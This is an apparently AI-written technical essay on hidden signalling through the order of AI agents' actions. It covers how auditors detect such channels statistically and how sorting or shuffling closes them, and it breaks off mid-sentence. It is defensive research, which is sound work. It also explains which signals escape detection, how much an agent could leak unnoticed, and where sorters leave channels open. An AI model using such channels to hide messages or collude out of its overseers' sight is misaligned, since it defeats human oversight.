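*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats detecting hidden messages as a choice between two explanations of what an observer sees. Either the sender is behaving as usual, or it is sending a hidden message. Each explanation assigns a probability to every possible observation. For an ordering channel, the first set of probabilities describes how the agent usually orders its actions, and the second describes the orders that signalling would produce.

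The auditor can raise a false alarm by mistaking an agent's habit for a signal, or miss a signal by mistaking it for habit. A stricter threshold for raising an alarm reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Suppose a task contains many pairs of commuting actions, A and B, and the agent habitually puts A first in 90% of them. If it used the pairs to send random-looking bits, it would put A first in 50%. A pair with B first is five times as likely under the signal as under the habit (50% against 10%), so it adds log2(5) = 2.32 bits of evidence for a signal. A pair with A first is less likely under the signal (50% against 90%), so it subtracts 0.85 bits.

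The auditor adds up these scores to get the log-likelihood ratio. If four of ten pairs have B first, the total is 4 × 2.32 − 6 × 0.85 = 4.2 bits, so a signal would produce this result about 18 times as often as the habit would. The Neyman–Pearson theorem shows that, for any given miss rate, no other rule gives fewer false alarms than a threshold on this total.

### How much evidence does each pair give?

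Relative entropy is the average score per observation when one of the explanations is true. If P is the true distribution and Q is the other, it is the sum of P(x) × log2(P(x)/Q(x)) over all possible observations x. If the agent is signalling, half the pairs score 2.32 and half score −0.85, so the pairs give an average of 0.74 bits of evidence against the habit.

Stein's lemma connects this average to the error rates. If the auditor fixes the miss rate and collects more pairs, each pair multiplies the lowest achievable false-alarm rate by about 2^-0.74, or 0.6. A false-alarm rate of one in a million corresponds to 19.9 bits, so reaching it takes about 19.9/0.74, or 27, pairs.

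| How often the habit puts A first | Evidence per pair | Pairs for one false alarm in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.33 bits | about 9 |
| 90% | 0.74 bits | about 27 |
| 75% | 0.21 bits | about 96 |
| 60% | 0.029 bits | about 680 |
| 50% | 0 bits | no number is enough |

In the last row, the agent has no preference among the orders. A random-looking signal then produces exactly the same mixture of orders as the agent's habit, so more data doesn't help tell them apart.

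These are first-order estimates, because Stein's lemma describes how fast the error falls in the long run and ignores small-sample effects. For the 90% habit and 27 pairs, the exact rule is to raise an alarm when 13 or more pairs have B first. This gives about one false alarm in two million but misses 35% of signals. With 50 pairs and a cut-off of 18, false alarms stay below one in a million and misses fall to 1.6%. An auditor who also wants few misses should plan for roughly twice as many pairs as the table gives.

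The figures also assume that the pairs are independent. If an agent that starts with B in one pair tends to do so for the rest of the trace, 27 pairs from a single trace may provide little more evidence than one pair.

### Cachin's measure of security

Relative entropy depends on which distribution comes first. Each pair gives an average of 0.53 bits of evidence against a signal when the agent is following its habit, and 0.74 bits against the habit when it is sending a signal. The 0.53 figure applies when the auditor fixes the false-alarm rate and wants to reduce misses. Reducing the miss rate to one in a million then takes about 38 pairs.

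Cachin used this second version to define how secure a hidden channel is. A channel is ε-secure if the relative entropy from ordinary behaviour to signalling is at most ε. A smaller ε means a better-hidden channel, and the channel is perfectly secure if ε is zero.

Under this definition, any detector that never raises a false alarm has at least a 2^−ε chance of missing a hidden message. For one pair of actions that the agent habitually puts in the same order 90% of the time, that minimum is 69%. In practice, such a detector would miss every message, because the agent's habit can produce any sequence of A-first and B-first pairs, so no sequence alone proves that a message is present.

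Cachin also warned that the guarantee is only as good as the model of ordinary behaviour. If ordinary messages are random strings of bits, encrypted text is perfectly secure, but a prison warden would not let prisoners exchange random strings. Similarly, if an agent's recorded habit is to read its files in random order, a signal in that order would be invisible, so the auditor should first ask why the agent has that habit.

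### What to measure in a longer order

Ten files have far too many possible orders for an auditor to learn the probability of each. Auditors usually reduce each order to one or a few numbers and compare those. This can lose evidence but never add any, because processing an observation can't increase the relative entropy between the two explanations, a signal and ordinary habit.

The most direct statistic is the share of traces in which one action comes before another. Ten files give 45 pairs, each with its own percentage. An auditor can also count which type of action directly follows which, as Oderinwale did with coding agents, but these counts stay the same if two reads are swapped.

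The Kendall tau distance summarizes a whole trace in one number by counting inversions, the pairs that are out of reference order. A random order of ten files has 22.5 inversions on average, with a standard deviation of 5.6. An agent that works down an alphabetical list and occasionally swaps two neighbours might produce two or three, so a run of traces with about 20 each would stand out.

The inversion count can't detect a message encoded in the choice between BCA and CAB, because both have two inversions. Averaging the counts loses more information. An agent that reads ten files alphabetically in half its traces and in reverse in the other half averages 22.5 inversions, the same as random order, although each trace has either none or 45. The auditor should therefore compare the whole distribution of counts, not only the mean.

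The Mallows model turns the inversion count into a full description of a habit. It has a typical order and a number φ between 0 and 1, and each inversion multiplies the probability of an order by φ. With three files, ABC as the typical order and φ = 0.5, the probabilities are:

| Order | Inversions | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 38.1% |
| ACB or BAC | 1 | 19.0% each |
| BCA or CAB | 2 | 9.5% each |
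| CBA | 3 | 4.8% |

With the same φ, ten files average 7.3 inversions. The auditor has to estimate only the typical order and φ, which takes far fewer traces than estimating millions of probabilities.

The model also predicts how far items move. *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (2020) gives an upper bound of 2φ^r/(1 − φ) on the chance that a given item is r or more places from its usual position. At φ = 0.5, the bound is 0.4% for ten places. A file that often moves ten places would therefore be strong evidence against such a habit, but not of a hidden message, because the agent may have started with a file named in an error message. Modeling an agent with several typical orders requires a mixture of Mallows models, one for each order.

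### Signals that move items only a short way

Estevez-Tapiador, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues (2008) found that a signal in the order of network packets can be noticed even if the sender never moves a packet far. In *On the distinguishability of distance-bounded permutations in ordered channels*, they compared schemes with a fixed limit on distance, of the kind Chakinala and colleagues had analysed, with the reordering that the network produces by itself.

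They measured the distance from the original order in four ways. For the order C, A, D, B and the reference order A, B, C, D, these work out as follows:

| Distance | What it counts | Value for C, A, D, B |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | Pairs out of order | 3 |
| Spearman's footrule | Total places moved | 6 |
| Spearman's rho | Sum of the squares of places moved | 10 |
| Ulam | Fewest items to take out and reinsert | 2 |

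The fourth measure is equivalent to Levenshtein distance, which counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into another. All four separated sequences with hidden data from normal ones, and Estevez-Tapiador and colleagues concluded that accurate and efficient detectors are easy to build.

One likely reason is that a limit on distance doesn't limit how many items move. If a sender uses every order allowed by the one-place rule equally often, it displaces about 55% of the items in a long sequence. In the heavily reordered recording that El-Atawy and colleagues chose for their tests, only about 14% of packets were out of place. Accidental reordering affects fewer packets than the signal does, but it can move some of them a long way.

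An agent may differ from a network in this respect. If it often swaps neighbouring reads even when it isn't sending a signal, short moves would be much weaker evidence of one.

### Compressing the order

Wendzel built a detector for reordered packets that doesn't need a typical order for comparison. It measures how well a program can compress the sequence, since regular sequences compress better than random ones.

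The detector takes 201 consecutive packets, which give 200 steps between them. For each step it records how far the packet number changed, followed by A if the change was odd and B if it was even. A perfectly ordered flow produces "1A" 200 times, or 400 characters. The compression program gzip reduces these to 27, for a score of 400/27 = 14.8. A low score suggests a signal. About 28% of ordinary flows had exactly the top score.

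The compression test comes from a detector for messages hidden in the pauses between packets. A sender that encodes bits as pauses repeats a few standard lengths, so its traffic is easier to compress than ordinary traffic, whose pauses are irregular. A signal in the order of actions has the opposite effect, so an auditor has to check whether a signal in the channel in question would make the data easier or harder to compress.

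To set the cut-off scores, Wendzel compared 454 ordinary flows with artificial signals that rearranged packets within groups of two, three or four. The ordinary flows had an average score of 10.7, and the signals averaged 4.0, 2.6 and 2.3. He then tested each group size on 720 flows with a signal and 720 without, and measured false alarms in a separate run on 1,156 ordinary flows.

| Packets per group | Cut-off score | Accuracy | False alarms among 720 flows | False alarms among 1,156 flows |
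|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 94.5% | 73 (10.1%) | 60 (5.19%) |
| 3 | 3.0 | 99.2% | 11 (1.5%) | 12 (1.04%) |
| 4 | 2.75 | 99.5% | 7 (1.0%) | 3 (0.26%) |

The numbers of false alarms can be calculated from the percentages in the paper. The first test gave higher false-alarm rates than the second at every group size, although both used the same detector and the same source of ordinary traffic. The rate was about twice as high for groups of two packets and almost four times as high for groups of four.

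The decision-tree program C4.5, which set its own cut-offs, raised the accuracy to 99.5% for groups of three and 99.8% for groups of four. On the 1,156 ordinary flows, it reduced false alarms to 0.6% and 0.09% respectively. The second figure corresponds to a single flow, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. For groups of two, accuracy rose to 95.9%, but only with an overfitted tree, and simplifying the tree removed the gain.

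Groups of two are the hardest to detect and carry the fewest bits per packet. Wendzel considered the method practical for groups of three or more, but recommended it for groups of two only where there is little traffic to check.

The experiment probably favoured the detector. The signals were synthetic and random, to represent encrypted messages, so they used all orders equally often and were not designed to resemble ordinary traffic. The ordinary flows came from NZIX, an old collection of recorded internet traffic, and modern networks may reorder traffic differently. The detector also needs a long sequence. Few agent traces contain 200 reorderable steps, so an auditor would have to join many traces, and differences between tasks would then affect the score.

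### When signals are rare

A test with equal numbers of signals and ordinary flows measures how well a detector separates them, but hidden signals are likely to be much rarer in practice. Suppose an auditor checks a million traces and 100 of them contain a signal. The table covers this case for two of Wendzel's detectors, at the false-alarm rates from his separate run, and for the calculated rule with 27 pairs and a 90% habit.

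| Detector | Signals found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of two packets | 99 | about 51,900 | 0.2% |
| Groups of four packets | 100 | about 2,600 | 3.7% |
| 27 independent pairs, 90% habit | 65 | about 0.5 | 99% |

The detector with 94.5% accuracy would give the auditor more than 500 false alarms for every real signal. The result in the third row is much better only because the calculation assumes the auditor knows the habit exactly.

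If one trace in 10,000 contains a signal, 13.3 bits of evidence are needed to make a signal as likely as not. The earlier result of four reversals in ten pairs gave 4.2 bits, which raises the probability from one in 10,000 to about one in 540.

Repeated observation helps. Wendzel points out that two parties with a hidden channel will probably use it more than once over several days, so investigators should count how many flows raise an alarm and look at how low the scores are. But repeated false alarms from the same agent aren't independent, because an unusual but harmless habit can set off the detector every time the agent runs.

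### When the habit changes

The calculated rule for 27 pairs raises an alarm at 13 reversals. If a model update reduces the share of pairs in which A comes first from 90% to 80%, the false-alarm rate rises from one in two million to about one in 1,000. At 70%, it is one in 28. The auditor therefore has to remeasure the baseline after every model update.

Cachin allows for part of this by letting the probabilities depend on outside circumstances that everyone knows, such as the weather or the news. For an agent, these would include the task, the tools and any error messages. But treating each situation separately leaves fewer traces from which to learn the habit in each one.

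Learning an agent's ordinary habits can take a lot of data. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes scoring runs known to be clean and setting the cut-off so that only the permitted share of them exceeds it. This method needs no formula for the habits, but it takes about 1,000 clean runs to reach a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, and about a million to reach one in a million, all under the same conditions as the traces to be tested.

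A badly chosen baseline can also produce a signal where there is none. In mid-2026, thousands of AI agents used a small German-language wiki as a message board. Murtuza (*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, 2026) tested whether different agents tended to edit the same page close together in time. The standard method is a permutation test, which shuffles the agents' names across the edits many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a result as extreme as the real one.

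A programming error made the first attempt appear to give strong evidence of coordination, with a probability of about 0.0005. The program had discarded all pairs of edits by the same agent before it shuffled the names, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs involved different agents and no shuffle could exceed that count. After the correction, the test showed that edits by the same agent clustered together, with no sign of coordination between agents. The statistic didn't measure the agents' communication, though they were clearly communicating, since almost a third of the edits contained relay messages.

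If an auditor compares an agent's traces with completely random orders, every normal coding agent will look suspicious, because it reads files before it edits them. Comparing only with orders that respect the dependencies between actions is better but still not enough, because a harmless agent also favors some of these orders over others. The right comparison is with traces from the same agent on similar tasks when it isn't signalling.

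### Tests on agent traces

Nobody seems to have published a test of an ordering-channel detector on AI agent traces. Liang and colleagues note that existing defences for agents largely overlook channels made up of legitimate actions.

The closest proposal is Ghanem's detector, which would combine several measures, including the entropy of an agent's call sequences, the timing of its actions and the statistical dependence between different agents' behaviour. He describes it for cases where several organisations run agents on shared infrastructure and none can inspect the others' models. The paper contains no measured results, and Ghanem labels all its performance figures as placeholders.

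The theoretical part, which doesn't depend on those figures, shows that the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most √(ε/2), where ε is Cachin's relative entropy measured with natural logarithms. For a single pair and a 60% habit, this limit is ten percentage points. If the monitor sees only a quarter of the signalling agents' messages, it gets at most about a quarter of the evidence and needs at least four times as many observations. Ghanem also suggests linking each agent's records across sessions, because a detector that starts afresh each time can't accumulate weak evidence.

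Other detectors use the order of tool calls to find attacks and malfunctions. *TraceAegis* (2025) records each tool's inputs and outputs and the relative order of the calls, then checks whether a new run fits the patterns of normal ones. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports its F1 score as above 0.94 but notes that it needs labelled templates for each scenario. Another detector in the same comparison, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, raised false alarms on 66.7% of harmless data. Neither result shows how well such a system would detect a message hidden in a normal-looking order.

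Looking inside the model may not make detection reliable when conditions change. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes detectors that read a model's internal activations to find agents that are secretly cooperating. These detectors perfectly identified the kinds of collusion they had been trained on, but did substantially worse when conditions changed.

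Some defences don't depend on detecting a signal. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* describes a monitor that puts record keys and batches of images into a fixed order before they leave the system, whether or not they contain a message.

### When a signal matches the habit exactly

If the orders an agent produces while signalling have exactly the same probabilities as its ordinary orders, the relative entropy is zero and every possible trace scores zero. No test based on order alone can then do better than guessing, no matter how many traces it examines or which statistic it uses.

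As with the agent that usually reads ten files alphabetically, the capacity is then at most the entropy of the habit. For a pair of actions, the limit is 0.08 bits if the agent takes them in the same order 99% of the time, 0.47 at 90%, 0.97 at 60% and 1 at 50%. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that, for a broad class of sources, hidden messages in long sequences can come as close to this limit as desired, so a defender can't count on the actual capacity being much lower.

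The theorem requires the signal's probabilities to match the habit's exactly, for combinations of actions as well as for each pair, and in every situation the auditor can tell apart. A habit that looks like 90% overall might be 99% on one kind of task and 70% on another, and a signal that matched only the average would still leave evidence. It is unknown whether a real agent could meet this condition. The habit's entropy is useful to a defender mainly as a cautious estimate of how much information could pass undetected. A thousand independent pairs with a 99% habit could hide about 81 bits, compared with 469 for a 90% habit.

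Order statistics can't reveal such a signal, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the receiver's reaction. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) examined that reaction in a simulated market where two AI sellers shared a code. A message starting with S meant "keep your price" and one starting with L meant "lower it". The test replayed the receiving agent's recorded prompt with the message reworded but its meaning unchanged, then did the same with a fresh copy of the model that had never been given the code.

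The researcher measured how much each agent's pricing decisions changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, after subtracting the variation that occurs when the message stays the same. With the code alone, the receiver's decisions changed by 0.59 more than the outsider's. In the three versions of the market without a code, the difference was between −0.10 and −0.01. A monitor that read only the sender's messages detected nothing in any of the 50 markets. One that read every seller's messages raised false alarms in nine of the ten markets with no collusion.

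This experiment was about wording, but the same test could work for order. An auditor could rearrange commuting items in the receiver's recorded prompt and see whether its next action changes. Rearranging is cleaner than rewording because every item stays the same. An outsider is still necessary, since language models can react to order even when it carries no signal. No trial of this version seems to have been published. It would work only when the receiver is an agent whose prompts the auditor can replay, not a person reading the log or a server that belongs to someone else.

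## Does sorting into a fixed order close the channel?

A defender can remove a signal even when it matches the agent's habits exactly and so can't be found by studying the order. Suppose a program collects the agent's three file reads and always passes them on alphabetically. The server gets ABC whether the agent asked for CAB, BCA or any other order. The agent can choose among six orders but the receiver can see only one, so the capacity falls from log2(6) = 2.58 bits to log2(1) = 0.

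Sorting items into one fixed order by a public rule is called canonicalization. It works because anyone who has the items and knows the rule can work out the delivered order, so the receiver learns nothing new from seeing it. If S is the set of items and D is the delivered order, the entropy of D given S is zero. The defender doesn't need to know the sender's code, its reference order or the agent's habits.

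Computer scientists have a similar result for stored data. A data structure (a way of arranging data in memory) is history independent if its layout reveals nothing about past operations beyond the current contents. Sorting a list of files alphabetically instead of by creation time makes it history independent. *History-Independent Concurrent Objects* (2024) cites a proof for structures that can get from any state to any other. If an observer can look at the memory several times, such a structure is history independent if and only if each state has exactly one layout.

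Random order is the alternative to sorting. According to *Practical Foundations of History Independence* (2015), several layouts are safe only if the program chooses among them using random bits that the observer can't see, and the observer has limited computing power and looks only once.

### What sorting leaves in place

Sorting removes only the information in the order. If an agent reads three of ten files, the receiver can still see which three it chose, so 6.91 of the 9.49 bits remain. The contents of each action, such as the wording of a search, can also carry information.

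If the agent can repeat actions, sorting also preserves the number of times each action appears. In the version of ProtoLeaks that allows repeats, sorting would reduce the 27 sequences of three requests to ten combinations, which can still carry up to 3.32 bits.

Even an agent that can send only one fixed message can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send it, as Alfredo Metere points out in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*.

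The sorting rule also has to break every tie between calls that differ. Suppose an agent makes twelve independent calls, all with different arguments, of which five are reads, three are searches and four are writes. A program that sorts them only by tool name, and otherwise keeps the agent's order, leaves 5! × 3! × 4! = 17,280 possible orders. The agent's choice among these can still carry 14.1 of the original 28.8 bits. To close the channel, the program also has to compare the calls' arguments, so that only identical calls tie.

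The program also has to sort the items in the form the receiver gets. If it sorts images by their exact pixels and then alters the pixels, the order depends on details that are no longer in the images, so the order can carry information again.

### Sorting actions that depend on each other

Plain alphabetical order would put "edit A" before "read A" and break the task. A sorter can respect the dependencies by repeating three steps:

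1. List the remaining actions whose prerequisites are all done.
2. Release the one that comes first under the public rule.
3. Mark that action as done.

Take the earlier task in which an agent reads three files, edits each one after reading it and runs the tests after all the edits. With alphabetical order as the public rule, the sorter works as follows:

| Step | Actions available | Action released |
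|---|---|---|
| 1 | read A, read B, read C | read A |
| 2 | edit A, read B, read C | edit A |
| 3 | read B, read C | read B |
| 4 | edit B, read C | edit B |
| 5 | read C | read C |
| 6 | edit C | edit C |
| 7 | run the tests | run the tests |

The procedure uses only the set of actions, the dependencies and the alphabet, not the order that the agent chose. These inputs are the same for all 90 valid orders, so all 90 give the same output and the capacity falls from 6.5 bits to zero.

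A method that looks equivalent can leave part of the channel open. Suppose a program swaps neighbouring actions whenever they are out of alphabetical order and no dependency forbids the swap, and stops when it can't make any more swaps. Consider three actions where C has to come before A, and B can go anywhere:

| Agent's order | Result of swapping neighbours | Result of the three-step method |
|---|---|---|
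| BCA | BCA | BCA |
| CAB | CAB | BCA |
| CBA | BCA or CAB, depending on which pair it swaps first | BCA |

If C must come before A, sorting by swapping neighbours can stop at either BCA or CAB, because getting from one to the other requires a swap that makes the alphabetical order worse. The receiver can tell these two results apart, so one bit still gets through.

The three-step method also fails if the agent supplies the dependencies, because the agent can then choose the order by declaring that B must precede A. Someone else has to decide which dependencies are real, and that is a separate problem.

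### How long can the sorter wait?

To put items in complete order, the sorter has to collect all of them before it releases any, because the last to arrive might belong at the front. If it can't wait that long, it can sort them in groups.

Suppose twelve independent items arrive one at a time, and the sorter alphabetizes and releases each group of four. The order within a group carries no information, but the agent still chooses which items go in which group. It can pick the first group in 495 ways and the second in 70, and the last four items form the third. That makes 495 × 70 = 34,650 distinguishable outcomes, or 15.1 bits.

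The same number comes from dividing the 12! original orders by the 4! orders within each of the three groups:

12!/(4!)³ = 34,650

In bits, sorting each group removes log2(4!) = 4.6 bits. The three groups together lose 13.8 of the original 28.8 bits, less than half.

Larger groups leave less capacity but take longer to fill. The table assumes that one item arrives each second and that the sorter releases a group as soon as its last item arrives.

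| Group size | Longest wait | Average wait | Distinguishable outcomes | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 seconds | 0 seconds | 479,001,600 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 7,484,400 | 22.8 |
| 3 | 2 seconds | 1 second | 369,600 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 3 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 34,650 | 15.1 |
| 6 | 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 924 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 11 seconds | 5.5 seconds | 1 | 0 |

A group size that works for a short list may do little for a long one. Sorting within groups of twelve closes the channel for a list of twelve items. For 1,200 items that could go in any order, it removes about 2,900 of 10,550 bits, leaving 73% of the capacity.

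Releasing groups on a timer can also leak more information than releasing groups of a fixed size, because the agent controls how many items fall in each group. If each of the twelve items can go in any of three time windows, and the receiver can tell the windows apart, there are 3^12 = 531,441 outcomes, or 19.0 bits. Fixing each group at four items reduces this to 15.1 bits.

A rolling buffer leaves more of the channel open than sorting in fixed groups of the same size. Suppose the sorter receives twelve items, holds up to four, and releases the alphabetically first one each time the buffer is full. The last three items in the alphabet always come out last, but the other nine can come out in any order. That leaves 9! = 362,880 outcomes, or 18.5 bits. With 1,200 items and a buffer of twelve, about 99% of the capacity remains.

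Tool calls are harder to sort than lists because an agent that waits for each result before making its next call gives the sorter only one call at a time. If the sorter holds the read of file B until the read of file A arrives, the agent will wait for B's contents and never ask for A.

Sorting the calls within each turn doesn't close the channel, because the agent can still choose which calls share a turn. With three file reads, up to 3.70 bits remain, more than the 2.58 bits in the order of three separate reads. To close it, the scaffold has to make the agent request all three files before it gets any of them, which isn't possible when the agent learns about one file by reading another.

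### Where the sorter has to be

The sorter has to act before the receiver sees the items. If the receiver runs the server that the agent calls, the sorter has to sit between the agent and that server. Alphabetizing the log afterward doesn't help, because the server already has the requests in their original order. If the receiver only reads a shared log, the sorter can act later, any time before the entries reach the log.

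Sorting the only copy of a log also destroys evidence. An auditor who wants to know how often an agent puts B before A can't find out from a log that always puts A first. The defender therefore needs to keep the original order somewhere the suspected receiver can't read it. This takes little space, since the sorter can store the order's Lehmer number next to the sorted actions, which is 13 for the order C, A, D, B.

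A sorter can also turn an ordering channel into a timing channel. Suppose it expects reads of A, B and C, which arrive one second apart, and it releases each read as soon as everything before it in the alphabet has gone out. The server always gets ABC, but the release times depend on the agent's order:

| Agent's order | A released | B released | C released |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
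| ACB | 1 second | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| BAC | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
| CAB | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| BCA or CBA | 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |

The server can distinguish five patterns, which carry up to 2.32 of the original 2.58 bits. Holding all three reads until the last one arrives makes the patterns identical.

### Metere's monitor for agent output

Metere's single-author 2026 preprint describes a monitor that checks everything an agent sends out. The monitor is part of a product from his company, Enclawed. Metere assumes that an attacker may control what the agent sends but not the system that runs the monitor.

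All outgoing text passes through one point, where up to ten stages examine or rewrite it. The first stage removes invisible characters, replaces lookalike letters and puts the keys of JSON records into a fixed order, so that the later stages get text in a standard form. If a stage fails while enforcing its rules, the monitor blocks the message, so a sorting failure doesn't let an unsorted record through.

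Metere tested key sorting with two programs. One hid random bits in the key order of a harmless message, and the other, which knew the code, tried to recover them. He ran 20 trials in each of two settings. In the default setting, only the first stage and a filter for passwords and other sensitive data could change or block messages. In the stricter setting, every stage could. Sorting reduced the measured capacity to zero in both settings.

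Metere measured capacity as mutual information, the average number of bits that the recovered data reveal about the hidden data. He argues that the receiver's accuracy is a poor substitute, because it is rarely exactly 50% in a small test. The second program was right about 48% of the time on the channels that the first stage handles. A common formula based on accuracy would give a capacity of about 0.001 bits per hidden bit, although the channel was closed.

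A correct sorter gives the same key order every time, so the result follows from the argument, and the twenty trials mainly check that the program does what it should. Twenty would be few for a defence that worked only some of the time.

The monitor flagged all the messages hidden in extra spaces, repeated punctuation or the choice of synonyms, but the default setting didn't stop any of them. Metere sets the stages that handle these channels to only watch at first, because they could damage legitimate messages. Sorting keys is less risky because it doesn't change what a record means.

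The monitor also sorts images. An agent can send a batch of four in 24 orders, so its choice of order can carry 4.6 bits. The monitor computes a fingerprint from each image's contents, using the standard function SHA-256, and sorts the batch by fingerprint. Metere reports that this reduces the capacity to zero, but doesn't say how many trials he ran.

The zero applies to a fixed set of images. A sender that alters an image also changes its fingerprint, and perhaps its place in the order, so a defender has to control the images' contents as well. The monitor limits changes to the pixels by rounding their colours. It has to compute the fingerprints after the rounding, so that the order depends only on what the receiver gets.

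Some image sequences have a meaningful order, such as the pages of a report or screenshots taken over time. The monitor therefore keeps the relative order of images digitally signed by a trusted program and sorts only the rest. This makes the defense depend on the trusted program. Metere accepts the risk that an attacker who takes control of the program can make it sign anything until it restarts.

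The signature he describes covers an image's contents and type. It would also have to cover the image's position to show that the trusted program chose the order. Otherwise the agent could rearrange signed images and the monitor would preserve the new order.

Neither test covers the order of an agent's tool calls or of whole messages, and no one seems to have published a trial of a sorter for either.

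### Fixed order in JSON and Git

Programmers already sort data for reasons unrelated to hidden messages, such as digital signatures. A signature depends on the exact characters in a record, so writing the same keys in a different order would change the signature. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020) is meant for this use and gives rules for writing a JSON record in exactly one way. The specification, also known as RFC 8785, is informational and not an official internet standard.

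The scheme sorts the keys of every record, including nested records. It forbids duplicate keys, removes optional spaces and fixes the format of numbers, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5. It sorts by the characters' numerical codes and ignores language settings, because two computers with different alphabetical conventions could otherwise sort the same keys differently.

The scheme doesn't change the order of items in a JSON array, because JSON treats that order as part of the data. For a record with five keys and a list of five search keywords, it removes the 6.9 bits in the order of the keys but leaves the 6.9 bits in the order of the keywords. A defender who knows that the search program ignores keyword order has to add a separate rule to sort the keywords.

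A system can follow the scheme and still leave the sender free to choose the key order. Rundgren and colleagues let programs send a record in its original form and use the sorted version only to compute and check the signature. All 120 orders of five keys then have the same valid signature, but the receiver sees which one the sender used. To close the channel, the system has to deliver the sorted version.

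Sorting can also make records harder for people to read. In an example from the specification, an address that starts with a person's name becomes a record in the order address, city, name, state, zip.

Git sorts directories too. It stores each as a "tree", a list of file names with their permissions and fingerprints of their contents. In *force deterministic trees on git push* (Hauth, 2021), a user asked Git's developers to enforce a fixed order, believing none existed. René Scharfe replied that Git had done so since its first version in 2005, whose documentation called a tree "uniquely determined by the set contents". Two identical directories therefore produce the same tree, whatever order their files were created in.

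Hauth's mistake came from how Git sorts subdirectories. Git treats a subdirectory's name as if it ended with a slash, and a slash comes after a full stop. The file "example.pem" therefore comes before the subdirectory "example", although ordinary alphabetical order would reverse them. An auditor who checks for sorting needs the exact rule, or valid data will look suspicious.

Git includes a checking program that reports unsorted trees. But Ævar Arnfjörð Bjarmason, another participant in the discussion, warned that banning bad data doesn't work well in practice, because people who change hosting companies need to upload their old history unchanged. A defender who introduces sorting will also have older records that don't follow the rule.

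### Sorting Bitcoin transactions

The Bitcoin proposal BIP 69 comes closest to using sorting against an ordering channel. A Bitcoin transaction has a list of inputs, which are earlier payments the sender is now spending, and a list of outputs, which assign the money to recipients. One output often returns change to the sender. For most transactions, the order of either list doesn't affect the payment.

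Atlas (2015), in *Lexicographical Indexing of Transaction Inputs and Outputs*, gave three reasons to sort them:

- Many wallets put the payment first and the change second, which tells anyone watching how much the sender spent and kept.
- Different wallet programs have different habits, so the order can reveal which one made the transaction.
- A malicious wallet could use the order to leak the owner's private key, and a thief could read it from the public record and take the money.

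The third is an ordering channel in the full sense. In one of the proposal's example transactions, the order of the 17 inputs and two outputs could carry 49.3 bits. Atlas considered random order as a remedy, but it is hard to prove that a program's choices are random, especially if its code is secret. If the order follows a fixed rule, anyone can check that the rule was applied.

The rule sorts inputs by the fingerprint of the earlier transaction and then by their position in it. It sorts outputs by amount and then by the script that says who can spend them. All this information is public, so the sorting can't reveal anything private, and people building a transaction together can agree on the order. Items that match on both fields count as equal.

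Gregory Maxwell objected, in an exchange with Atlas, that a strict order would conflict with future features that depend on order. Atlas replied that this wasn't a problem as long as the rule was optional. But because it was optional, only some wallets adopted it, which led to the main later criticism.

In *Implement bip69 (Lexicographical Indexing of Transaction Inputs and Outputs)*, RHavar (2018) asked the developers of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, to adopt the rule so that users could check that their wallets weren't leaking information. The developer nopara73 answered that until everyone sorted, sorting would reveal more than random order. An observer who knew that Bitcoin Core always sorted could rule it out as the source of any unsorted transaction.

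Later that year, Ryan Havar, the developer who had made the request, described how this helps someone trace money in *Transaction Input/Output Sorting* (2018). Suppose a wallet that always sorts makes a payment with two outputs, and one of them is later spent in an unsorted transaction. That output almost certainly went to somebody else, so the other is probably the change.

About 60% of transactions followed the rule at the time, but many did so by chance, because a short list is often already in order. Havar estimated that 42% would follow it if every wallet used random order. By that estimate, if the wallets that didn't sort used random order, about 31% of transactions came from wallets that sorted.

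Havar suggested sorting with a secret key instead, so that the order would look random to outsiders but the wallet's owner could still check it. His request to Bitcoin Core did not succeed, and he closed it in October 2018. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) includes sorted inputs and outputs among the features that can identify a wallet. In *refactor(wallet)!: remove TxOrdering::Bip69Lexicographic* (2024), nymius removed the BIP 69 sorting rule from the Bitcoin Dev Kit, a set of tools for building wallets, arguing that it had reduced privacy.

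This criticism doesn't undermine the case for sorting an agent's actions, because the critics wanted to hide which program made a transaction, while a defender against an ordering channel wants to stop the order from carrying a message. If only some agents have their actions sorted, an observer may be able to tell which ones, but still can't learn anything from the order of those actions.

RHavar argues that when every wallet transaction should be in order, a single one that isn't shows at once that something has gone wrong. The same check works for an agent's output, and a long list that bypasses the sorter is unlikely to be in order by chance. For ten items in random order, the probability is about 1 in 3.6 million. For two items it is one in two, so an auditor has to check many short lists to be confident that the sorter is working.

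## Does shuffling the items close the channel?

A program that collects the agent's three file reads could also pass them on in random order. If every order is equally likely, the server gets CAB one time in six, whether the agent asked for ABC, CAB or any other order. The delivered order is then statistically independent of the agent's choice, so the capacity falls from 2.58 bits to zero, as it does with sorting.

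After a shuffle, the receiver can still see how many of each item arrived. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, each either a read or a search. There are 2^100 possible sequences, which can carry 100 bits. After a uniform shuffle, the receiver can learn only the number of searches. That number has 101 possible values, from 0 to 100, so it carries at most log2(101) ≈ 6.7 bits, the same as if the calls were sorted.

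With k kinds of call and n calls, the number of possible tallies is (n + k − 1)!/(n! (k − 1)!). For 100 calls this gives:

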